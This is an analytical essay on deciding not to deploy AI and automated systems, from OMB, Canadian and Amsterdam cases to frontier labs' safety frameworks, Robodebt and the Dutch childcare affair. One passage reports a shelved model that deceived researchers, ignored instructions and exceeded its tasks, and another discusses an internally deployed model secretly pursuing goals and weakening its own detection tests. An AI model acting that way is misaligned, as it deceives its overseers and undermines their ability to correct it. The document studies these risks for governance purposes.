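The impact assessment includes some of what ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. The agency must compare the AI's expected benefit with its existing processes and document the potential impacts "of using or not using AI". Someone who took no part in development must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. But the memorandum does not specify a result that should lead to refusal. An agency could find that the AI performs slightly worse than its staff, record this properly and still deploy it.

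The duty to stop also has exceptions. Small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive any of the practices after determining in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary. OMB also expects this officer to "champion their agency's AI goals", which gives the person who grants waivers a professional interest in seeing AI used, and the independent reviewer works for the agency too.

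Agencies can set a stricter policy. The National Archives grants waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

After the April deadline, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported on what 28 agencies had done. The clearest results were these:

| Agency | Uses stopped or moved back | Waivers or reclassification |
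|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Four rolled back to an earlier stage or retired; 90 deployed uses documented | None reported |
| State | One pilot retired | None reported |
| Labor | Paused or discontinued any that fell short; no number given | None reported |
| Energy | None reported | One waiver; two uses reclassified as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | None reported | One use reclassified as not high-impact |

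In total, agencies stopped or moved back five identifiable uses, issued one waiver and made three reclassifications. The true numbers are probably higher, since five large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor posted an updated inventory. The rule should cover systems such as Homeland Security's Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database.

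It's also unclear whether the rule caused the five stops. A State Department spokesperson told FedScoop that the department had decommissioned nothing, even though the status of one of its pilots had changed to "retired" in the inventory. Agencies retire software for many reasons, including cost. Reclassifying a system is much easier than fixing or stopping it, but it may also be correct. Two of the three reclassified uses were general office assistants from Microsoft, which seem unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about people's rights.

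The record of stopped systems will also be short-lived. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires an agency to list a discontinued use as "retired" in one inventory, but lets the agency omit it from later ones. A city official who wanted to learn why Veterans Affairs had withdrawn a tool would need to find the inventory from the right year.

A person harmed by a system that an agency should have stopped can't rely on the memorandum in court, because OMB states that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". The claimants against SyRI could use a treaty, but an American in a similar position would need another law, such as one against discrimination.

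### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government grades its automated decision systems by impact instead of setting one minimum standard for all of them. Since 2020, a directive has required departments to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a long questionnaire about a system's purpose, data and effects. The resulting score places the system in one of four levels, from Level I for little or no impact to Level IV for very high and often irreversible effects.

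Higher levels require stricter safeguards, including more expert review, fuller explanations to the people affected and, at Levels III and IV, a human who makes the final decision. Even a system with the maximum score could be deployed with enough safeguards.

However, the level also affects who has to approve the system. The department's most senior official approves Level III systems, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, approves Level IV systems. The assessment therefore at least sends the most dangerous proposals to people outside the project who can refuse them, although they have no fixed test to apply.

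A department can also avoid that scrutiny by earning at least 80% of the available points for mitigation, which reduces the system's impact score by 15%. A system that began at 80% of the maximum, in Level IV, would fall to 68%, in Level III, and the ministers would no longer have to approve it. Rewarding safeguards is sensible, but they don't change the system's purpose. Recent versions of the questionnaire include questions on non-automated alternatives and on what would happen without the system. A department has to consider these questions, but it can proceed even if its answers are poor.

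### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's experience is the closest real equivalent to the welfare example. The city wanted a better way to choose which welfare applications to investigate, and to avoid repeating the discrimination in earlier Dutch fraud detection. Its model, Smart Check, scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published a detailed account of the project in 2025.

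The city took far more care than the law required. It chose a model whose scores staff could explain, limited it to 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous applications, and left out age, gender, nationality and postcode. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, consulted outside experts and tested the results for bias. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data until the difference had largely disappeared.

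The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project. Some members thought applicants needed help more than suspicion, and reweighting could not address that objection.

In 2023 Amsterdam ran a pilot of about three months. The model scored real applications while caseworkers continued to select cases in the usual way, so the city could compare the two. The main results were disappointing:

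- The model flagged more applicants for investigation than the caseworkers did, although the city had hoped for fewer investigations.
- It was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.
- It was biased again, this time against women and Dutch nationals.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023 and informed the city council. His reason was that the model had not delivered the fairer and more effective selection that would have justified using it. The city had spent roughly half a million euros on the project.

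It is impressive that Amsterdam stopped, because the developers could have reweighted the data again and run another pilot. Part of the measured bias may also have been chance, since three months of applications is a fairly small sample.

The pilot left open whether a city should score welfare applicants. If the model had performed well, Amsterdam would probably have used it despite the Participation Council's objections. The city went back to selection by caseworkers, whose past decisions had helped make the first model biased. The city was justified in dropping the model because it was no improvement, but applicants still depended on a flawed process.

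### What made refusal possible

Three features recur in these cases, though few have all of them. The decision-maker was separate from the project, a test existed before anyone knew the result, and the people affected had some way to object.

| Case | Separate decision-maker | Test fixed in advance | Role of those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Yes, legislators | Yes, the use itself is banned | Can complain or go to court |
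| New Orleans | Yes, the city council | Yes, until the council relaxed it | Could lobby and vote |
| SyRI | Yes, a court | Yes, but broad: a fair balance | Organisations could sue |
| French schools | Yes, the CNIL and a court | Yes, but broad: necessity and proportionality | Organisations could sue |
| M-25-21 | No, officials of the same agency | Partly: required practices, no required result | Can give feedback; no right to sue under it |
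| Amsterdam | Partly, an alderman in charge of the department | Yes, the aims of the pilot | Advisory council without a veto |

Separating the power to stop a system from the organisation that runs it seems to matter most when that organisation wants to continue. The Dutch government defended SyRI in court and the French region wanted its gates, so neither would have stopped on its own. Groot Wassink ran the department that built Smart Check, but he answered to an elected council and could end the project without losing sales. M-25-21 lacks this separation, which may help explain why agencies reported so few stops.

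A test fixed in advance can work even if it is quite vague, as long as someone independent applies it. "Fair balance" is no more precise than NIST's "reasonable" risk tolerance, but a judge applied it and had to publish reasons. An organisation that judges itself needs a much more precise test. Amsterdam's pilot worked because the city had a clear comparison with its caseworkers and acted on the result.

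The right to object matters partly because it brings out information. Without the lawsuit, few people would have known how little the state was willing to disclose about SyRI. The right to object is also the feature the city could most easily add to its own procedure, for example by letting an applicants' group demand a council vote before the model goes into use.

This evidence comes mainly from systems that somebody stopped. Many systems that went ahead may also have had independent reviewers, clear tests and angry residents, so these cases can't prove that the three features cause refusals. Refusals can also be temporary. ChatGPT was back in Italy within a month, and the New Orleans police had facial recognition again in less than two years.

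## Companies that have held back their own systems

In most of these cases, somebody outside the project stopped the system. The companies that build the most capable AI models have also written rules for stopping themselves. If these rules work, a developer can decide against deployment without an outside authority, and it matters less that technical standards leave the decision out.

### How a frontier safety framework works

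A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI. Twelve companies published one after a summit in Seoul in 2024. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The company defines capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's, for example, is a model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon.
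2. It tests new models to see whether they have reached a threshold.
3. It specifies the safeguards that each threshold requires, such as filters that block dangerous answers, or security that stops thieves from copying the model.
4. If a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company delays its release, and sometimes its further development.

The company may release the model only if the model's capability is below a threshold or its safeguards are at least as strong as required. This is a real test for deployment because it specifies a result that leads to a refusal, unlike ISO/IEC 42001. But the company chooses both the threshold and the required strength of the safeguards, so it can move these limits, like the city manager's.

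The test is also narrow. The supplier of a welfare model that wrongly delays payments to hundreds of families would easily pass, because the model falls far below a threshold about weapons that could cause a pandemic.

### The commitments of three developers

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

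Anthropic's current policy requires a delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It then has to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
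- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It then has to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

In any other situation, Anthropic doesn't have to pause. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the rewrite broke Anthropic's commitments.

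At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. If they justify going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company. The policy became stricter on this point in April 2026, when the trust gained the power to demand outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic must also explain in those reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. British ministers have to answer much the same question when someone applies to use radiation in a new way, but Anthropic answers it about its own models.

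OpenAI loosened its rule earlier. Its first framework, from 2023, allowed it to release only models that posed a medium risk or less. In April 2025 it announced that it would consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, as Fortune (2025) reported. The first change is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI already scored models with their safeguards in place, so a dangerous model with good safeguards could count as medium. The second matters more, because a rival's careless release can now raise the level of risk OpenAI will consider.

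OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership decides, overseen by a board committee. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, welcomed the framework's attention to models that misbehave when used inside the company. But it said the framework generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

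In the 2025 update, OpenAI also moved political manipulation out of the framework and into its terms of service. It returned to the subject in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI wrote that document to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so an outside rule probably led OpenAI to restore a subject it had dropped.

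Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Before a model that has reached one can be generally released, its developers must write a safety case, and a governance body inside the company must find it adequate. The third version, from September 2025, mostly tightened the framework, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and extending the reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models. However, Google has written that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

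### An assessment of twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared all twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Working at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies, they scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria for identifying, evaluating and treating risks and governing the process. For each of the 780 scores, they provided quotations from the framework, an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

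Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have written much better frameworks using only existing practices.

The researchers' ideal for go/no-go decisions is stricter than NIST's. It calls for a company to state how much risk it will accept, match each level of danger to a level of protection, and commit to pausing if it can't achieve that protection. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when writing about pausing, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, although Anthropic got 75%.

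These results measure what companies promise, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring also takes some subjective judgement. They conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies than to outsiders who want to hold them to account. That seems right, since an outsider can't show that a company has broken a promise that it "may consider" pausing. The assessment is also partly out of date, because Anthropic replaced the highest-scoring text about two months later.

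### Systems that companies withheld

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to press accounts cited by Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

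This is a clear case of non-deployment, because OpenAI built a model it expected to be a major improvement and refused to release it on the evidence of its own tests. Deception is not one of the three areas with thresholds in the 2025 framework, so OpenAI seems to have applied a broader standard than those thresholds. The refusal also hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because its customers already had a new model, GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier the same month. OpenAI then released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

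Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, for a different reason. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, to let them repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. The company's published policy probably didn't require this either, since none of its thresholds concerns cyberattacks. The restriction was more like a controlled trial than a refusal. It dealt with who should have the model, a question that a simple choice between release and no release leaves out.

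In an older case, the concern was how a system was used rather than a dangerous capability. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire features of its face-analysis service that inferred people's emotions and attributes such as gender and age. It cited privacy, the lack of scientific consensus on what "emotions" are, and the difficulty of inferring them reliably across regions and groups of people. Microsoft closed the features to new customers immediately and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. It kept the technology for an app that describes the world to blind people.

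Microsoft's internal standard required a system to be fit for purpose, meaning a valid solution to the problem it was meant to solve. Product standards that require fitness for purpose usually take the purpose for granted. Microsoft applied the idea more strictly and found that it may not be possible to build a good system for reading emotions from faces. It reached this finding more than two years before the EU banned emotion recognition at work and in schools.

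Google, by contrast, in February 2025 removed its list of AI applications that it would not pursue. It had published the list in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military drone project. The list covered weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that contravene international law and human rights. Under its new principles, Google commits to developing AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI.

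The company replaced its list, which ruled out weapons projects, with principles that weigh benefits against risks, and no outside body had to approve the change. Under the list, an engineer could object to a weapons project without estimating its benefits. Now the engineer has to persuade managers who want the contract that the project's risks outweigh its benefits.

### A threshold and a delay at Anthropic

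Anthropic's policy faced an unusually direct test in autumn 2026. The company considers its automated research threshold met if AI can replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped achieve in one year progress that would otherwise take two.

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from Anthropic's figures that it was 1.97. The public wording was accurate but did not show how close the figure was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

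On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. No automatic delay followed. Under the policy, crossing this threshold leads to ambitious security research, extensive logging of AI development, more testing of the models' behaviour and outside review. It leads to a compulsory delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors.

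On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. News reports differed on what had stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general releases, while *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described a delay in training.

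Of these cases, a delay before training comes earliest, when nobody yet knows what the model could do, but Anthropic still intends to build it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He writes that the risk depends heavily on how people build AI, so whether to build it was never the only question. This is a reasonable point about a technology that many companies are developing, but it also means that Anthropic's leaders start from the view that somebody should build the next model, as British ministers do with nuclear reactors.

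### When competitors release anyway

Anthropic says it gave up its unconditional promise because one company's restraint may not make the world safer. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one can no longer do research on the most advanced models. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much the careful developer's presence improves its competitors' behaviour, which is hard to measure. Anthropic also acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in advance.

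The argument becomes dangerous when every company uses it. Suppose three companies each have a model that is too risky to release. Each points out that the other two will release theirs, so its own model would add little to the total risk. All three then release, and each can describe its decision as responsible. If each had kept to a fixed limit, none would have released. Stelling and colleagues note that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

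Anthropic's two compulsory delays are meant to prevent this, but the company accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether either one applies. A company rarely knows what its rivals will have in six months.

### Use inside the company

A company that withholds a model from the public may still use it every day. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. There appeared to be no rules for this when they wrote. They expected companies to have strong reasons to keep their best models to themselves, because a model that can do AI research helps its owner build the next one faster than competitors can.

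One of their main concerns is a model that secretly pursues its own goals. If a company uses it to write code, run experiments and train its successor, the model could pass on those goals or weaken the tests meant to detect them. Refusing to sell the model would not prevent this. The other concern is that one company could gain enormous power before anyone outside it noticed.

How much a refusal achieves therefore depends on the harm. Keeping a model from the public works well against criminals who would use it to make weapons, as long as nobody steals it. It works badly against a model that deceives its developers, which was one of the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision to shelve that model was about its release, and not releasing a model doesn't in itself prevent staff from using it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that, for several kinds of misbehaviour, catastrophic harm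 is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use.

Companies have begun to fill the gap. Anthropic's report describes a review before internal deployment, and the 14-day wait applies to one of the riskiest internal uses. California now requires large developers to publish frameworks that cover internal deployment. But outsiders mostly learn about these models after internal use has begun. If Anthropic determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly, its policy gives it 30 days to publish an analysis.

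### What voluntary gates have achieved

Defenders of these policies can fairly reply that the policies have produced results. No technical standard or law is known to have required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview or Microsoft to stop selling emotion recognition. A manager working under ISO/IEC 42001 could have accepted the remaining risk in all three cases. OpenAI and Anthropic also acted before any general release, while the Dutch court stopped SyRI years after it became law.

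Holding back a system may also cost a company less than people assume. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it counts against the view that investors always punish a company for slowing down.

These cases are better evidence that some people at AI companies will refuse a release than that the companies' written thresholds work. The decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond what their published thresholds clearly required, so the outcome depended on the judgement of a few executives. Different executives, or the same ones with less money, could have released the models without obviously breaking their own rules. Outsiders also cannot count the models that a stricter company would have withheld.

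Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. The company is also working on a policy on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

California has made companies partly answerable for their own promises. A large developer that violates its published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives firm commitments some force, but cautious legal departments now have a reason to replace "will pause" with "may consider pausing".

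## What the omission costs

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for delaying a release, but most organisations that build or buy AI have no such rules, and the standards they follow don't require any. That omission could waste money and work on systems that people abandon late, harm people whom AI is used to judge, give buyers false assurance and leave nobody accountable. There is evidence that all four happen, but much less evidence that a missing clause in a standard causes them.

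### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Chappidi and Singh reviewed about 160 papers, reports and articles and sorted the reasons for abandoning an AI system into six categories. They then applied the categories to cases from a public database of AI incidents and from their own survey of people who commission, build or monitor AI.

The database, the AIAAIC Repository, had 2,109 entries in October 2025. Chappidi and Singh searched the organisations' responses for words such as "scrapped" and "suspension" and found 143 entries. They excluded 52 that didn't involve an AI system or in which the organisation had kept or restored the system, leaving 91 cases of abandonment, about 4% of the database. In 77 of these (85%), the organisation had already deployed the system. About 5% ended at the proposal stage and another 5% during a pilot.

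The 28 usable survey responses described 12 systems that organisations had abandoned and 5 that went ahead although the respondent thought they shouldn't have. Respondents considered another 23 systems justified. The reasons in the survey were very different from those in the database:

| Reason for abandonment | Database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
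| Feedback or resistance from stakeholders | 48 or 45 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 38 or 37 | 1 |
| Problems during development | 26 or 23 | 14 |
| Limited resources | 4 | 9 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3 or 10 | 9 |

Where there are two figures, the first comes from the paper's text and the second from its summary table. Most differences are small, but the figure for organisational dynamics is too uncertain to use.

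The two samples differ partly because the database consists of public controversies, and a project that a team quietly drops after a month seldom becomes one. The 85% therefore can't be used to estimate the share of all abandoned systems that had already reached the public. Only one of the 12 abandoned systems in the survey had reached deployment when its team gave up, although two others were being retrained. But the survey is small, and its respondents volunteered through professional networks such as LinkedIn.

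Most respondents reported no specific process for deciding whether to build a system, and one wanted "a centralized AI strategy for the organization". In one of the five cases that went ahead, the respondent had warned a client that a system for extracting details from leases would make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

### Money and work lost to late abandonment

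In two of the cases that Chappidi and Singh describe, nobody could measure what the system was supposed to predict. One team wanted to identify fishing vessels with a high risk of labour abuses, but gave up while it was still defining the problem, before spending much on the system. The developers of an algorithm for predicting criminality abandoned it only after building it. Two other teams in the survey had trouble getting reliable answers to train on, but trained their models anyway and stopped later.

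Neither outcome has a known cost, so nobody can calculate the total waste. Amsterdam spent half a million euros on Smart Check, which gives some idea of what a careful project costs when it ends at the pilot stage. That money bought useful evidence, however, whereas discussing beforehand what the criminality algorithm would measure could have revealed its problem.

Much of the available guidance comes too late to prompt that discussion. *AI LEGO* (2025), a paper on early design work, notes that many tools for responsible AI detect problems when the data sources and task definition are already hard to change. Anna Kawakami and colleagues, as cited by Chappidi and Singh, found that most toolkits assume somebody has already decided to build the system. The toolkits that *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) examined were also largely meant to fit into AI development. In response, Kawakami's group worked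 with American public agencies and community advocates on a guidebook of questions for deciding whether to pursue a proposal, which shows that such guidance can be written.

### How campaigns end an algorithm

After deployment, the decision to stop often depends on outsiders. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 algorithms that people had campaigned against. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them, in at least one place, and were still using the other 16. The researchers divide the process into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or be missing:

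1. **Discovery:** people learn that the algorithm exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before the public knew.
2. **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence, for example by testing the algorithm or requesting public records.
3. **Dissemination:** they publicise what they have found.
4. **Dialogue:** the organisation responds, sometimes by denying the harm.
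5. **Decision:** the organisation repairs, keeps or abandons the algorithm, or a court or legislature forces it to stop.
6. **Death:** the organisation replaces the algorithm, and people seek redress for what it did.

Two American cases show how much it can matter whether an algorithm's harms are discovered before or after it is deployed. Arkansas introduced an algorithm that sharply cut the hours of home care for many disabled people, and it took three years and a court ruling to end its use. Missouri announced a similar algorithm before using it. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients, and the state dropped the plan before anyone lost care.

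Every decision that came through a court or an enforcement agency took much longer than the others, often several years. Lawyers for people in Idaho who had lost home care spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement. Stopping also became harder once other work depended on the algorithm. When courts ruled against systems for allocating care, officials had to quickly create a new process and train people to do the assessments.

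Most organisations that abandoned an algorithm didn't reconsider its past decisions. Johnson and colleagues, for example, found no sign that anyone looked again at the job applications a discarded hiring tool had rejected. Britain's exam boards were an exception, replacing all the grades an algorithm had assigned with grades based on teachers' assessments.

Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public information, so their study can't be used to estimate how often harmful algorithms stay in use. The Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University looked more broadly in *Automating Public Services* (2022), a study of 61 systems that public bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled. Common reasons included doubts about effectiveness, legal challenges, and criticism from journalists and campaigners. An agency can often investigate effectiveness and legality before deploying a system,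 so at least some of these cancellations probably came later than necessary.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an unusually well-documented case of a system that many people had the chance to stop. Its central calculation was a simple division, and the scheme involved no machine learning.

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, which was often recorded as the whole year. It treated any resulting overpayment as a debt.

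Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, this is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have had income while telling the department that they earned nothing. The system then raises a debt that the person doesn't owe.

Staff had previously checked about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and by late 2016 the department was sending out 20,000 letters a week. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme gives these figures in its overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Recipients had to disprove debts that were up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

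The table lists the main opportunities to stop the scheme. It draws on the same overview and on the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

| When | Who | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services | Whether averaging was consistent with the law | They advised that it might not be, but the other department continued |
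| Early 2015 | Cabinet | A plan to save money | The proposal didn't mention averaging, and Cabinet approved it |
| 2015 | Department of Human Services | A pilot of the process | About 60% of recipients didn't respond; a brief on the results never went to the department's head |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman | Accuracy, legality and service | Officials misled the Ombudsman, who found that the system raised accurate debts from the available information |
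| 2017 | PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy | Problems in running the scheme | The department never took delivery of its critical report |
| From 2017 | A tribunal | Individual debts | It cancelled some debts because averaging didn't prove them; the department kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm | Whether averaging was lawful | Its draft advice said no, and the department never had it finalised |
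| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | Whether averaging could prove a debt | The answer was no, and the government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

Several of these reviews concerned how to run the scheme or whether a particular person owed money. The lawyers considered whether the scheme could go ahead, but their advice had little effect until a court case forced the government to act. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the Commission found that the pressure to deliver savings meant "it was never an option to stop".

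A proper test for deployment could have used evidence the department already had. In 2014 its analysis found that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from those that staff calculated by hand. Almost any limit on wrong debts would have ruled the scheme out. Comparing the scheme with the existing process would also have cast doubt on the forecast savings, because the 20,000 manual checks a year had focused on the largest and most likely overpayments. The Commission thought these checks had probably already found most of the money.

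But I can't see a form with a go/no-go box stopping the people who ran this scheme.

Officials knew that averaging probably required a change in the law, and they removed it from the proposal before Cabinet saw it. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question about the legal position. Morrison rejects the findings. Officials who were prepared to alter the proposal in this way could also have written a favourable assessment, so a test would have needed an independent reader with access to the evidence.

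Several of the Commission's recommendations would provide one. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommends that departments attach legal advice to new proposals, document the assumptions behind expected savings and publish the rules that automated systems follow. It also suggests a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle, but did not accept a further call to make Cabinet documents easier to obtain.

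The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, when its unfairness was already apparent. The scheme continued for almost three more years. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

The scheme cost about A$971 million to run and wind back, and saved A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million, according to figures the prime minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. It was meant to save A$4.7 billion, AAP reported. The net loss excludes the wider costs to society, which the Commission didn't try to measure, and a further A$475 million in compensation the government agreed to pay in September 2025.

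Many recipients described lasting distress at being treated as cheats. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts. It linked a third death to one of the scheme's letters and was confident there had been others.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and often demanded that they repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a model to select applications for closer checks, and applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. (SyRI, the system that a Dutch court stopped, was separate.)

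Refusing to deploy the model would have protected some of these families. But officials and courts also interpreted the law so strictly that a small mistake could cost parents a whole year's benefit, and investigators identified many families without using the model. With a more lenient rule, the same model would have done much less damage.

### False assurance

Robodebt also shows how governments can use a limited review to defend a whole scheme. In a 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised many technical problems but concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report to journalists, opposition politicians and welfare groups as proof that the scheme was lawful and appropriate.

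An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could be even easier to misuse, because the auditor doesn't have to consider whether a system should exist. Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants, announced in 2025 that it had obtained one. That year, an American court allowed people who say the software discriminates by age to pursue their case collectively. Workday denies the claim. The certificate is weak evidence for either side, because how well a company is managed doesn't determine whether its product discriminates. An employer could still take it as a reason to stop asking questions, but nobody seems to have studied how often this happens.

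Product standards can create a similar impression. Part 1 of ISO/IEC 30150, published in 2022, sets out a general model for user interfaces that recognise and respond to people's emotions. Since February 2025, the EU has banned most systems that infer emotions at work and in schools. A supplier could therefore follow the standard and build something that no employer in the EU may use on its staff.

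The committee did nothing wrong by describing the technology, which has lawful uses elsewhere. But an employer in a country without a ban could take the standard as an endorsement. A sentence in the scope clause could help prevent this.

### Accountability that falls on no one

Bill Shorten, the Australian minister who presented the Robodebt findings, said that in their evidence Scott Morrison blamed the Department of Social Services, which blamed the Department of Human Services, where officials blamed one another. The Australian Public Service Commission did not find that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct until 2024, four years after the scheme ended.

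A signature alone would not have solved this. In February 2015, Morrison signed his agreement to develop the scheme along with any necessary changes to the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the following month said no such changes were needed. A useful record of a deployment decision therefore has to include what the person approved and on what conditions, so that a later change requires a new decision.

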